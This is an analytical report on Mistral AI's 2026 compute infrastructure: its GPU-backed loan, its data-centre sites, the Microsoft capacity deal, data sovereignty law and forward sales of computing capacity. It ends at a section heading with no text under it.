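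The loan comes to about $60,000 per GPU, but each one may have cost more or less than that. According to Gide, the money "will contribute to funding" the GPUs, so Mistral may have paid part of the bill itself. Linklaters, the banks' law firm, says the loan also covers installation, operation and maintenance. If Bird & Bird's figure of €1 billion for the whole Essonne project is right, the loan covers about 72% of the cost.

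Gide adds that the data centre "will notably be made available to Nvidia". This could mean that Nvidia was going to rent some of the capacity, which would make it Mistral's supplier, shareholder and customer. It could also be a clumsy way of saying that the site uses Nvidia's designs. The second reading seems more likely, because Linklaters does not mention a rental arrangement.

### Why banks lend against GPUs

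A bank that finances GPUs can recover its money from the income they earn while the borrower is in business. If the borrower fails, the bank can sell the GPUs or find someone else to run them. Nvidia's chips are better security than equipment built for one factory because they are standard products with many possible users.

Borrowing appealed to Mistral because it did not have to sell shares. Selling $830 million of shares at its September 2025 valuation would have given new investors almost 6% of the company.

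Linklaters calls the deal Europe's first "limited recourse" financing of GPUs. If the borrower doesn't repay, the bank can claim mainly the equipment it financed and the income from that equipment, plus any guarantees the borrower has given, rather than everything the borrower owns, as with an ordinary company loan. The novelty is this structure, since borrowing for GPUs was not new in Europe. Nscale had announced its $1.4 billion GPU-backed loan in February, and Fluidstack had earlier arranged GPU financing for European AI laboratories with the Australian group Macquarie.

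CoreWeave's lenders can rely on take-or-pay contracts with large customers. Mistral had only just taken on its first cloud customers, and it intended to use much of the site to train its own models, which would bring in no rental income. The banks were therefore probably relying mostly on Mistral's other sales and on the €1.7 billion it had raised from ASML and others, regardless of any formal limits on their claims.

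### If the GPUs lose value too quickly

New generations of GPUs do more work for the same electricity, so older ones lose value even when they still run perfectly. A lender is at risk if they lose value faster than the borrower repays the loan. Suppose the equipment cost $75,000 per GPU, the banks lent $60,000 of that, and Mistral repays it in equal parts over five years. These terms are hypothetical, as are the two rates at which the equipment loses value.

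| | Loan still owed per GPU | Value if it falls 25% a year | Value if it falls 45% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $60,000 | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| After 1 year | $48,000 | $56,000 | $41,000 |
| After 2 years | $36,000 | $42,000 | $23,000 |
| After 3 years | $24,000 | $32,000 | $12,000 |
| After 4 years | $12,000 | $24,000 | $7,000 |
| After 5 years | $0 | $18,000 | $4,000 |

If the equipment's resale value fell by 25% a year, the banks could always recover the loan by selling it. At 45%, they would be short from the first year to the fourth, with the largest gap, about $13,000 per GPU or $184 million in all, after two years. Based on McKinsey's figures, the rental price of the older H100 fell by about 18% a year between 2023 and 2025. Resale values usually fall faster than rents, because a second-hand buyer also gets fewer years of use.

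The banks lose nothing from a shortfall as long as Mistral keeps paying. If it stopped, they would have to find a buyer or another operator, and limited recourse could leave them with part of the loss. Limited recourse also makes it cheaper for a borrower to default and hand over the equipment. Mistral would have strong reasons to keep paying, since it needs the GPUs to train its models and will need more loans.

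If Mistral repaid the debt over five years at 8% interest, again an assumption, it would owe about $232 million in the first year, more than half of its annualised revenue in January. To cover that, it would have to earn $1.92 per GPU for every hour of the year. At the list price of $4.40 an hour that McKinsey gives for a similar GPU, customers would have to rent the machines 44% of the time. At half the list price, which a large customer might well negotiate, they would have to rent them 87% of the time. Neither figure includes the cost of electricity, staff or the building.

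### Who built the site

Eclairion, which owns and runs the building, belongs to the investment firm HPC Group. The fund manager Tikehau Capital had put €160 million into the business by February 2025, according to DCD.

Mistral came to Eclairion through the French government, which contacted data-centre companies in 2024 to find enough power to keep Mistral's computing in France. BeBeez's *Vive la révolution* (2025), an account of a visit to the site in April 2025, reports Eclairion's head of development, Charles Huot, as saying that nobody else in France could supply 40 MW that year. The reporter saw four large, empty steel platforms. Mistral was to fill two of them with 66 containers of computing equipment, each with 20 racks and a 600 kW power supply. Workers were digging up tarmac because the new transformers were 30 centimetres bigger than the old ones and did not fit.

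Two other companies were supposed to help, with Scaleway supplying the hardware and Fluidstack building the cluster. How they planned to divide the work is unclear. In March 2026, Mistral had still not disclosed whether its deal with Scaleway remained in place.

Bloomberg reported on March 18, 2026 that Fluidstack had pulled out of both the Mistral project and a planned 1 GW data centre at Bosquel, in northern France, according to The Energy Mag's *Fluidstack Abandons $11B France AI Data Center Projects, Pivoting to US expansion* (2026). Fluidstack had won larger contracts in the United States, above all a $50 billion agreement to build data centres for Anthropic. That agreement is worth about 60 times Mistral's loan, which helps explain the decision. Mistral had lost the contractor for what was meant to be Europe's largest GPU supercomputer to an American competitor.

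Fluidstack may have done much of the work before it left, since the first racks had arrived eight months earlier, but Mistral's own staff clearly did some of it too. Lacroix, the chief technology officer, told an audience in May about "fixing compute trays and fixing fibers" to get full speed out of the hardware, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Vibe, expands into industrial AI* (2026). Compute trays are flat units that slide into a rack, and the fibres are the optical cables between racks. In a cluster that trains one model at a time, a single bad cable can hold up thousands of GPUs.

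### When the site opened

Fluidstack had promised in February 2025 that the first GPUs would be working by that summer. By the April visit, the plan was for GPUs to arrive in June and for the data centre to start up before the end of the year. BeBeez's *Mistral AI raises $830m in debt financing for data center in Paris* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Mistral intended to start operations by the end of June, and concluded that the project was running late.

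The Bruyères-le-Châtel site was late, but part of it was already working. Mistral's timeline puts the GB200s in production by February 2026, and Lacroix said in May that the site had been training models since early in the year. The later date probably applied to the GB300s that the loan was paying for. Some reports called the data centre "planned", and Quartz called it new, which gave the impression that nothing was there yet. In June NVIDIA described the first deployment as operational and the 44 MW data centre as still under construction, which fits a site that opened in stages.

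The first GPUs entered production at least five months later than originally promised. Mistral does not appear to have announced a formal opening by December 2026, or confirmed that all 13,800 GB300s were running. It was listing GB300s among the GPUs in its cloud by late May, so at least some were probably running.

### Counting the GPUs

The site's 44 MW works out to about 3.2 kilowatts for each of the 13,800 GB300 GPUs, nearly twice what a GB300 needs. At RISE's figure of 120 kilowatts for a rack of 72, each GPU draws about 1.7 kilowatts, including its share of the rack's other equipment. The 13,800 GPUs would fill 192 racks and use 23 MW. The other 21 MW must serve the older GB200s, storage, networking and perhaps cooling. Laurent noted that Mistral did not say what share of the 44 MW the GB300s would take.

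The 18,000 GB200 "systems" that NVIDIA described in June as already running cannot fit alongside the 13,800 GB300s, even if each "system" is a single GPU. If all 44 MW went to GPU racks, it could power about 26,400 GPUs. After the GB300s, that leaves enough power for at most 12,600 GB200s.

The 18,000 were probably not somewhere else either, because NVIDIA was describing the deployment announced in Paris in 2025, which was the one in Essonne. The original plan was for 18,000 GB200s from Scaleway, and BeBeez suggests that Mistral chose the newer generation instead. Mistral's timeline shows it took at least some GB200s first. Most likely it switched partway through, and NVIDIA repeated the old total with the old model name. NVIDIA's figure and Mistral's contradict each other if taken literally. The earlier estimate of 4,200 GB200s and 13,800 GB300s still fits the power supply, but so would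 several thousand more GB200s.

### Les Ulis and the 200 MW target

At its AI Now Summit in Paris in late May, Mistral announced a second French site, a 10 MW data centre at Les Ulis, also in Essonne. It was due to open in the third quarter of 2026 and would run only inference. Mistral AI's *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026) gives the reason as "direct control over capacity" at a time when training and inference increasingly use the same hardware. A company that rents its inference capacity therefore competes for the same scarce machines as everyone who trains models.

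Inference also suits a smaller, separate site, because Mistral can send each request to whichever site has spare capacity. Ten megawatts could power at most 6,000 GPUs of the kind used at Bruyères-le-Châtel, at 1.7 kilowatts each.

Mistral is a tenant at Les Ulis too. Digital Realty (2026), an American data-centre company listed in New York, announced on May 28 that it would host a 10 MW Mistral cluster at its Paris South campus. This is almost certainly the Les Ulis site, because the size, area and date match. Digital Realty's selling point is that many companies already keep equipment on its campuses, so they can connect to Mistral's machines over short, private links. Mistral did not own the building at any of its three sites, although Mensch told the summit that an AI provider needs "to own the full stack".

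| Site | Landlord | Mistral's share of the power | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruyères-le-Châtel, France | Eclairion (French) | 44 MW | Partly running |
| Les Ulis, France | Digital Realty (American) | 10 MW | Due in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Borlänge, Sweden | EcoDataCenter (Swedish) | 23 MW | Due in 2027 |

The three sites add up to 77 MW. When it announced the loan, Mistral said it wanted to "secure" 200 MW across Europe by the end of 2027, on the way to 1 GW by 2030. It had to find another 123 MW in about a year and a half. "Secure" may only mean signing contracts, which would be much easier than having the machines running by then.

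Some of the obvious sources of that power looked doubtful. Eclairion expected another 60 MW at Bruyères-le-Châtel by 2027, but other customers were already queuing for it, so the expansion to 100 MW described in early reports was not necessarily for Mistral. The 1.4 GW campus near Paris could not open before 2028. The Swedish site had more room, with 250 MW in its first phase, but Mistral would have to share it with CoreWeave and others.

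VentureBeat puts the total investment in Mistral Compute at €4 billion. If that covers all 200 MW, it comes to €20 million per megawatt. At that rate, the missing 123 MW would cost about €2.5 billion, more than three times the March loan. At the €52 million per megawatt implied by the Swedish announcement, those 123 MW would cost €6.4 billion. Even allowing for doubts about what the Swedish figure covers, €4 billion looks low.

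### What the first customers could buy

By late May, Mistral AI was offering its cloud at three levels. Customers could rent bare-metal servers, use a cluster that Mistral managed, or use Private AI Studio, which let them develop and run models through APIs without managing the servers. Mistral promised that customers could move between levels without rewriting their software.

The clusters used GB300 GPUs and InfiniBand XDR, a fast network designed for supercomputers. XDR carries 800 gigabits a second through each port, so it could move a 70 GB model between two machines in less than a second. Mistral built the network at a 1:1 ratio, so all the servers can send data at full speed simultaneously. Designers of cheaper networks assume they won't. But during training, the GPUs repeatedly stop to exchange results, all at the same moment, so a bottleneck would slow them all down.

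Customers got both Slurm and Kubernetes. A drug company, for instance, might request 72 GPUs through Slurm to train a model on its research papers. Slurm would queue the job until enough machines were free, run it, and then release the machines. The company could then run the finished model for its chemists on Kubernetes, which would start a new copy whenever one failed.

Mistral's training suite offered three ways to adapt a model:

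- **LoRA** leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones, which is the cheapest option.
- **Full fine-tuning** changes all the weights, usually with examples of the task the customer has in mind.
- **Continued pre-training** feeds the model a large body of new text, in this case more than 100 billion tokens, or pieces of words.

Even the last of these would use little of the site's capacity. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight per token, so running 100 billion tokens through a model with 24 billion weights takes about 1.4 × 10²² calculations. If each GPU performs 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, a cautious assumption for a GB300, the job takes 4,000 GPU-hours. One rack could finish it in two and a half days, for about $17,600 at McKinsey's list price. Mistral would need thousands of such jobs a year to keep its GPUs busy, so steadier income was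 likely to come from inference or from customers who reserved large blocks of machines.

Mistral offered network isolation between customers and encrypted disks, with the option for customers to hold their own keys. It listed four international certificates covering information security, quality, environmental management and energy use. It also cited II-901, a set of French government rules for protecting sensitive information systems.

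Mistral published no prices. Interested companies filled in a form with the number of GPUs they needed, from fewer than ten to more than 5,000, over a quarter of the 18,000 first announced. The form invited them to become "design partners" and help shape the product, so Mistral was evidently still deciding what to sell two months after its first customers arrived.

It did not name those customers either. Airbus, BMW and ASML appeared at the May summit as partners in engineering projects, not as customers renting computing capacity. The most detailed example came from BNP Paribas, where a platform for Mistral's models and others had reached 65,000 users. The bank was a launch partner of the cloud and one of the lenders that financed its GPUs, but it ran Mistral's models on its own premises for security reasons.

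Koyeb's role in the cloud is unclear. The clusters ran on Slurm and Kubernetes, not on Nomad, the scheduler at the centre of Koyeb's platform. This is consistent with Koyeb's earlier reasons for rejecting Kubernetes, which mainly concerned running small applications from unrelated customers side by side. A customer with its own cluster does not have that problem. VentureBeat reported that Mistral had built Koyeb's platform into Mistral Studio, its service for developing AI applications, to support installations both in Mistral's cloud and on customers' premises. If so, Studio would be the first Mistral product known to use Koyeb's technology. But VentureBeat gave no source or technical detail, and Mistral did not mention Koyeb in its description of the cloud.

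## July 2026: Microsoft buys capacity, and what European independence means in practice

On July 21, 2026, Microsoft agreed to use part of the computing capacity that Mistral was adding in Europe. Microsoft and Mistral (2026) called this a "multibillion dollar commitment". Microsoft, one of the three American companies that dominate Europe's cloud market, was the first customer Mistral had named for its computing capacity.

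### What Microsoft agreed to pay for

Mistral was to install thousands of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs. Microsoft would use some of the capacity to develop AI and run its own cloud and AI services. Customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, would be able to develop software in Mistral's French data centres, according to *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* (Dastin, 2026), a Reuters report that draws on a joint interview with Mensch and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith.

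Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft strikes 'multi-billion dollar' deal for Mistral's AI computing power* notes that the companies disclosed neither the exact value of the deal nor the amount of computing power. They also didn't disclose Microsoft's share of the capacity, the start date or the sites, and Mensch declined to give Reuters any specifics. Mistral had announced Vera Rubin GPUs only for its site in Sweden, so Azure customers in France might start on older GPUs, or Mistral might put some of the new ones in another French site. In May, Mensch had mentioned an 80 MW project in France for 2027.

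Patience (2026) reports in *Microsoft and Mistral Expand Ties. Sovereignty, or Just Optionality?* that Microsoft described its commitment as following the production of Vera Rubin rather than as a fixed multi-year contract. If Microsoft can leave when the next generation of chips arrives, its commitment gives Mistral's lenders weaker security than the long take-or-pay contracts that CoreWeave borrows against.

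Microsoft agreed to pay Mistral for computing and took no new shares in the deal, although headlines said it would "fund" Mistral's expansion. It already had a stake in Mistral from earlier rounds. Neither company has said whether Microsoft will pay any of the money in advance. Stanciuc (2026) interprets the lack of new shares as a cautious response to the EU's earlier antitrust scrutiny of the two companies. That is plausible, but a company that needs GPUs has no particular reason to buy shares as well.

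### How much capacity the money could buy

Mensch had recently given a figure that helps to estimate the size of the deal. On May 12 he testified under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence. He said that 1 GW of AI computing takes an investment of about $50 billion over five years, or $10 billion a year, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026). That is $10 million per megawatt per year. If Microsoft pays at least that much, and spreads its payments over five years, the most it could get is:

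| Total paid over five years | Capacity | Share of the 77 MW announced by June | Share of the 200 MW target for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 40 MW | 52% | 20% |
| $3 billion | 60 MW | 78% | 30% |
| $5 billion | 100 MW | 130% | 50% |

The five-year term is an assumption, and in a shorter deal the same money would buy more capacity each year. Even $2 billion, about the least that "multibillion" can mean, could buy half the capacity Mistral had announced at its three sites. Mistral therefore had to build much more or leave little for its own research and its other customers.

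The deal may not be very profitable. Mensch estimated that a company serving its own models could earn about $20 million a year from each megawatt, twice the cost. Creative Strategies estimated that GPU clouds earn $7 million to $13 million, which at the same cost would range from a $3 million loss to a $3 million profit. Vera Rubin GPUs should rent for more than the older GPUs used in that estimate, and Mistral probably wouldn't sign a deal at a loss. But it would probably earn more by running its own models on the same machines, if it had enough customers for those models.

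### Mistral's models in Microsoft's products

The agreement also gave Mistral a much larger sales channel. Microsoft added two Mistral models to Foundry, its service for building AI applications. Medium 3.5 is a general model, and OCR 4 turns scanned documents into usable text. Microsoft also added Medium 3.5 to Copilot Studio, where companies build their own assistants. Both services offer the models worldwide.

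Customers can run the models in Foundry, tune them and connect them to their own documents. They cannot use them to train smaller, cheaper models, a process called distillation, although Microsoft allows this with its own models, according to Patience.

Companies can also run Mistral's models through Azure Local, Microsoft's software for providing Azure services on a customer's own servers. These servers can stay connected to Azure or work with no outside connection. A weapons manufacturer, for example, could install Medium 3.5 in a closed factory network and use it to search maintenance manuals. Nobody could switch the system off from outside or read the manuals over the internet. The factory would still need Microsoft and Mistral for updates, so if it lost either company, the system would keep working but gradually fall out of date.

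The offline option is mostly a convenience for Medium 3.5, because its weights are open and companies can already install it without Microsoft. OCR 4 is proprietary, and developers rarely let customers run proprietary models offline because someone could copy them. Patience says the offline option covers OCR 4 too, but Dastin mentions only open models for Azure Local.

Microsoft and Mistral planned to sell together, pay for customers' trials and hand out Azure credits. That should help Mistral sell its models, but a company that builds its application with free Azure credits has less reason to move to Mistral Compute later. Microsoft also still sells competing models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

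### An anchor tenant or a new dependence

According to Patience, Microsoft has described its role at Mistral as that of an anchor tenant. A shopping centre often signs an anchor tenant, one big shop, before construction starts, because banks lend more readily when they know who will pay the rent.

Mistral needed a large, long-term customer. Mensch told the inquiry that American companies could afford to build before they had customers, and that Mistral would like to spend more but lacked the demand. With long-term buyers, he said, a company can borrow and build faster than its rivals. At his price of $50 million per megawatt, the 123 MW that Mistral still had to find in June would cost about $6 billion, some 15 times its annualised revenue in January. Mistral would need a great many banks and manufacturers as customers to match the demand from Microsoft. La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3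 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026) also argues that European industrial projects often lack a big customer before the capacity is complete.

Mistral AI launched its cloud in 2025, arguing that AI infrastructure should not belong to two or three powerful companies. A year later it was reserving part of that cloud for Microsoft, one of those companies, and European customers cannot use the GPUs that Microsoft occupies. In May, Mensch had warned that rich American companies would take most of France's spare electricity within two years. Microsoft would now get some of that electricity through Mistral.

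The danger to Mistral is mainly financial. As a customer, Microsoft can stop buying, but it can't shut down Mistral's cloud the way it could when Mistral rented servers from it. The risk grows with Microsoft's share of the capacity. If Microsoft used 20% of 200 MW and left, Mistral could probably find other customers for the GPUs, but if it used half, its departure could leave Mistral unable to repay its loans.

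Mensch told the inquiry that Europe needs leverage, which it gets by making some digital services itself and exporting them. He does not think sovereignty means isolation, and by his standard, selling computing to Microsoft is progress. The sale also keeps the operator's profit in Europe, where Mistral can spend it on research. But the leverage is small. Microsoft has its own data centres and rents from many other companies, so it could replace Mistral much more easily than Mistral could replace it.

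### Where the data is

European companies had a new reason to care about such distinctions. In June the US government had briefly paused foreign access to two advanced models from Anthropic, and Dastin reports that this made technological independence more urgent in Europe. How well Mistral protects a customer from a similar interruption depends largely on how the customer uses its models.

| Way of using a Mistral model | Where the processing happens | Who runs the service | Could a US court order the operator to hand over data? |
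|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's software on the customer's servers | Customer's premises | The customer | Only if the customer is under US jurisdiction |
| Mistral's European endpoint | Europe, with exceptions | Mistral | Possibly |
| Azure service on Mistral's GPUs | France | Microsoft and Mistral | Yes, for data Microsoft controls |
| Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft's cloud | Microsoft | Yes |
| Azure Local without a connection | Customer's premises | The customer | Only if the customer is under US jurisdiction |

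In August, Mistral made regional endpoints generally available (Mistral AI, 2026). An endpoint is the internet address to which a customer's program sends requests, and customers can now choose one in Europe or the United States. Processing stays in the chosen region except for "limited, safeguarded transfers to sub-processors", which are outside companies that handle data for Mistral.

How much this exception matters depends on what Mistral sends and to whom. A billing company that receives only the number of requests learns little, but a company that checks requests for abuse might need to read the text. A hospital that must keep patient records in Europe should therefore look up the sub-processors and the transfers described in Mistral's Trust Center before relying on the endpoint. Customers who run the models on their own servers can avoid the problem.

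### What American law can reach

Mistral's American business could bring it under the CLOUD Act. The company says it has a strong presence in the United States, and it now offers inference there. A US court could fairly easily justify demanding an American customer's data from the US endpoint. The outcome is much less certain for a French hospital's data stored in Essonne. The court would have to consider how much business Mistral does in the United States and whether that business is related to the data.

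The act covers only data that a provider holds or controls, so dealing with American companies does not automatically expose everything:

- **Nvidia** sells Mistral the chips but does not normally hold the data that customers process on them.
- **Digital Realty**, the American landlord at Les Ulis, controls the building and the power. It probably does not control the data on Mistral's servers, and encrypted disks would be of little use to it without the keys.
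- **An American sub-processor** may have to disclose whatever Mistral sends it, even if Mistral itself is out of reach.
- **Microsoft** may have to disclose its own customers' data, even when that data is on Mistral's machines in France.

Dastin writes that the July deal gives regulated industries an alternative to US-controlled infrastructure, which is its main selling point. The machines themselves are outside US control, but if a bank uses them through Azure, Microsoft probably still manages the bank's account and stored data, and US authorities can serve Microsoft with a warrant. The bank would have better legal protection if it rented the same GPUs directly from Mistral. Microsoft's presence in the same building does not make Mistral's direct customers more exposed.

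Audrey Herblin-Stoop, Mistral's head of public affairs, told the inquiry that a sovereign cloud must be free of foreign control and that its data must never be subject to American jurisdiction. Mistral cannot easily prove that its own cloud meets this definition, because it does business in the United States.

### Who runs the sites and the software

Mensch told the same hearing that Mistral buys servers, connects them and runs the clusters, but leaves the buildings, transformers and cooling to partners. He also called Mistral's part in the planned 1.4 GW campus near Paris "very minor", a small shareholding. One part of the campus will supply Mistral and another will supply hyperscalers. In 2025 Nvidia had described Mistral as one of the campus's developers, which suggested a much larger role.

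Depending on a landlord is less risky than depending on a cloud provider. A landlord can interrupt the power, but it does not decide which customers get access or what software they run. Mistral makes those decisions on its own clusters using Slurm and Kubernetes, free programs that nobody can disable remotely. Koyeb's platform is less independent because it relies on Google and Cloudflare.

Ownership of the machines behind Mistral's endpoints is less certain. In February, some of its services still ran on American hyperscalers' servers. La Clé Publique says the European option runs on infrastructure that Mistral manages, but that could include rented servers. The US endpoint very likely runs on rented machines, since Mistral has announced no American site.

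### Nvidia and US export rules

All the GPUs Mistral has announced for its data centres come from Nvidia. At the hearing, Mensch said Europe could "obviously not" compete in AI without depending on outside suppliers.

If Washington stopped exports of these chips to Europe, Mistral's existing GPUs would keep working. If 3% of them failed each year and Mistral could not replace any, it would still have 91% after three years. But its competitors elsewhere would have newer chips by then, and Mistral might lose access to Nvidia's software updates and repairs. The plan to grow from 77 MW to 200 MW would stop almost at once, since most of it relies on chips that Nvidia has yet to deliver.

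This is still a much slower threat than losing a cloud service, which a provider can cut off in a day. Mistral would have time to look for other chips, and its customers could keep working in the meantime. La Clé Publique similarly distinguishes between importing chips and also having to rent nearly all computing from foreign hyperscalers.

Under the Microsoft deal, a ban or a production delay affecting Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs would make Mistral lose revenue as well as machines, because Microsoft's payments depend on the GPUs' arrival. But a ban would also hurt Microsoft, so the deal reduces the risk of one by giving an influential American company a reason to oppose it.

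### SecNumCloud, the French standard

French organisations with very sensitive data can look for SecNumCloud, a qualification that the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, grants to cloud services. LSTI's *What is the SecNumCloud Qualification?* calls it the strictest French standard for cloud providers; LSTI is one of the companies ANSSI has authorised to assess them. SecNumCloud has more than 360 technical, operational and legal requirements, according to Wimi (2026), a French software company that obtained the qualification in May. In one decision, ANSSI (2025) qualified a service for three years and confirmed that it offers protection from non-European law.

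Mistral Compute does not appear to have the qualification, and Mistral has not announced that it is seeking it. None of the certificates and rules Mistral listed for its cloud in May can replace the qualification.

Nvidia's chips are unlikely to keep Mistral from qualifying for SecNumCloud, because a French operator has already qualified with Google's software. In December 2025, ANSSI's *Décision de qualification d’un service* (2025) approved S3NS, a cloud that the French defence company Thales runs with Google's technology. According to Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*, S3NS controls the operation, the data and who can access it, and can inspect the source code. Mistral's business in the United States and its sub-processors may be harder to deal with.

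French buyers who need a SecNumCloud-qualified cloud can already use some of Mistral's models, but on a competitor's service. According to Deun in *OUTSCALE enriches its offering with Mistral Embed & Mistral Medium*, Outscale, which belongs to the French software company Dassault Systèmes, offers both models on its qualified cloud. Embed turns text into numbers so that computers can search it by meaning. Until Mistral Compute qualifies, the most cautious French customers may well pay Mistral for its models and Outscale for computing.

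### The proposed EU law

The European Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act builds on ideas that France tried with SecNumCloud, according to Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*. *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (Covington, Inside Global Tech, 2026) explains the Act's four assurance levels. Nobody has assessed Mistral Compute against these levels, but its structure suggests where it might have trouble.

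| Level | Main requirements | Likely position of Mistral Compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure, assets and customer data in the EU | Within reach, if transfers to sub-processors do not break the rule |
| 2 | Operating staff in the EU, an EU security certificate, audits of foreign software, separation from subsidiaries outside the EU | Possible, but Mistral would have to separate its US business and get Nvidia's software audited |
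| 3 | Ownership and control in the EU, with exceptions for approved countries | Probably meets the ownership test |
| 4 | No exceptions on ownership, a high-level security certificate, and no foreign control over the development of any software component | Very difficult with Nvidia's software |

No cloud provider can fully meet level 2 yet, because the EU has not adopted the certificate that level requires. To meet level 4, Mistral might have to replace Nomad and Consul, two American programs that Koyeb's platform uses.

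Almost all providers that sell to the public sector would need level 1. Public buyers would also have to give some credit for European research and hardware. The proposal suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120, which would matter mainly in close contests. Mistral would do well on research and badly on hardware.

The law could also help the companies that rent data-centre space to Mistral, because every member state would have to designate at least one zone where data centres get their permits within 12 months. The Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, according to Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026).

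Mensch expects little from protective rules. He told the inquiry that new regulation usually favours big companies, because they can afford compliance staff and have more lobbyists in Brussels. He would rather have governments buy more European technology. He roughly estimated that public customers accounted for 20% of Mistral's software revenue, so the law would directly affect only a small part of its current business.

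Some supporters of a European cloud doubt the proposal for other reasons. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report by Irion (2026) and Zuzanna Warso for the think tank Open Future, argues that the law would probably preserve the status quo. In their view, it treats dependence on foreign clouds as an information security issue and does too little to build open European alternatives. Their conclusion is plausible, because level 1, the general minimum, is open to American companies. Governments and EU institutions would decide when to require higher levels based on risk assessments, and might do so for only a few services.

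Members of the European Parliament were still working on the text in November, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). *Cloud and AI development act*, a briefing that month by the Parliament's research service, reports that several European groups support the proposal, while others, mostly from outside the EU, object to it as discriminatory. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final version and could change the requirements for any of the four levels.

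## August to December 2026: Advance sales of computing capacity, new investors and the revenue target

On August 11, 2026, three weeks after the Microsoft deal, Mistral began selling European companies computing capacity it had not yet built. Under contracts called European Compute Units (ECUs), customers commit money in advance for several years of access. Mistral also repeated its plan to build up to 1 GW of capacity by 2030, about 13 times the total it had announced for its three sites.

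*Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls the contracts a forward sale. The gigawatt in the title was Mistral's target for 2030, not the amount it had sold. Mistral did not disclose the unit price or how much capacity buyers had reserved.

### From signature to use

Lacroix, Mistral's technology chief, has said that buyers commit for around five years and cannot leave early, according to Stanciuc. In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer paying €10 million a year for five years would commit €50 million in all.

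When the manufacturer signs, it gets a claim on machines, most of which don't exist yet. Mistral adds the €50 million to other buyers' commitments and can show banks the total. If the banks lend, Mistral leases space, orders GPUs and connects them. In Essonne, this took about a year from the agreement for the building to the first production work.

Once the capacity opens, the manufacturer can exchange its units for any product on Mistral Compute. It might first rent bare-metal servers to train a model on its engineering records, then use the remaining units to run the finished model for employees. Under an ordinary five-year lease on training servers, it would still be paying for machines it no longer needed. Few companies know how they will use AI in three years, so being able to switch products makes a long commitment easier to accept.

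It is unclear whether buyers pay in advance, and whether the five years start at signature or when the machines are ready.

### Who carries the risk

The starting date matters if construction runs late. If the five-year term starts at signature and the capacity opens 18 months later, the manufacturer has only three and a half years to use what it bought. If the term starts at opening, it gets the full five years but has to rent capacity elsewhere in the meantime. A delay would also hurt Mistral, which would owe interest on its loans before the machines brought in any revenue.

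Falling prices could cost a buyer even more. Renting one GPU around the clock for five years at a fixed $4.40 an hour, McKinsey's list price, would cost $193,000. Renting it one year at a time would cost $135,000 if prices fell by 18% a year, as they recently did for the H100. A five-year buyer would therefore need a discount of about 30% to break even. If GPUs became scarcer and prices rose, the fixed price would be cheaper.

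Who bears this risk depends on what a unit is, and Mistral has not publicly explained that. A unit could be a fixed amount of computing, like a block of prepaid hours, or a credit that the customer spends at current prices.

| Risk | Who bears it if a unit is a fixed amount of computing | Who bears it if a unit is a credit |
|---|---|---|
| The capacity opens late | Mainly the buyer | Mainly the buyer |
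| Rental prices fall | The buyer | Mistral |
| Rental prices rise | Mistral | The buyer |
| The chips become outdated | The buyer, unless it can switch to newer ones | Mainly Mistral |

thenote.app, summarising a VentureBeat article, compares ECUs to power-purchase agreements. In such an agreement, a company promises to buy a wind farm's electricity for many years, which helps the developer borrow the money to build it. The comparison explains the financing well, but electricity is as useful in the fifth year as in the first. An hour on a five-year-old GPU is worth much less than an hour on a new one.

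### The first five buyers

The first to sign were the Spanish travel-booking software company Amadeus, the French technology consultancy Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM, ASML and the French state financial institution Caisse des Dépôts.

Stanciuc objects that an order from an investor is weaker evidence of demand than one from an outsider, and ASML is Mistral's main shareholder from the 2025 round. She adds that one of the five customers, Caisse des Dépôts, is the French state itself. Caisse des Dépôts also part-owns Bpifrance, which has invested in Mistral and lent it money.

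The objection is sound with regard to demand. If investors value Mistral at 20 times its revenue, each extra €1 of annual sales adds €20 to the valuation and about €2 to a 10% stake. In theory, ASML could therefore gain by ordering computing capacity it did not need. Nothing suggests that it did, and it has many uses for GPUs in designing its complicated machines. Caisse des Dépôts may have been pursuing industrial policy as well as buying a service. Amadeus, Capgemini and CMA CGM are better evidence of commercial demand because Mistral did not name any of them as investors in its 2025 or 2026 funding rounds.

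Mistral replies that long commitments determine what gets built, and that no single participant could secure capacity on this scale alone. A lender cares less about why a customer signed than about whether it will pay for five years, and ASML and a French state institution are very likely to. Because customers can't leave early, an ECU also resembles the take-or-pay contracts that CoreWeave borrows against. It may be better security for a loan than Microsoft's larger commitment, which is tied to the production of one generation of chips.

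### Chinese models and guaranteed service

On the same day, Mistral opened its platform to other developers' models, starting with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 runs on the same infrastructure and under the same regional controls as Mistral's own models. TechCentral.ie's *Mistral to host external models, GLM first* (2026) gives the example of a customer that uses Mistral's models for general tasks and GLM-5.2 for complex programming, without needing a second cloud provider.

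When Mistral runs the Chinese model on its own machines, customers keep some of the European independence that the service sells, because their text does not have to go to Z.ai and Z.ai cannot switch the model off. They would still depend on Z.ai for improved versions, and it is hard to check a model's weights for hidden faults or political bias.

Hosting competitors' models lets Mistral earn money from customers who prefer them. It will probably earn less from these customers than from users of its own models, because any cloud company can download GLM-5.2 and offer it at a lower price.

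Mistral also introduced a Priority Tier for applications that need to run without interruption. Customers get custom limits on how many requests they can send and a contractual promise about uptime, the share of time the service works. Mistral's announcement did not give the promised percentage, and the tier was still in public preview.

To guarantee service, Mistral has to hold some GPUs in reserve or interrupt less urgent work when demand peaks. It said it was the only European AI laboratory that offered both guaranteed service and a choice of region. That comparison leaves out European cloud companies that do not train models.

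### Samsung and the €3 billion round

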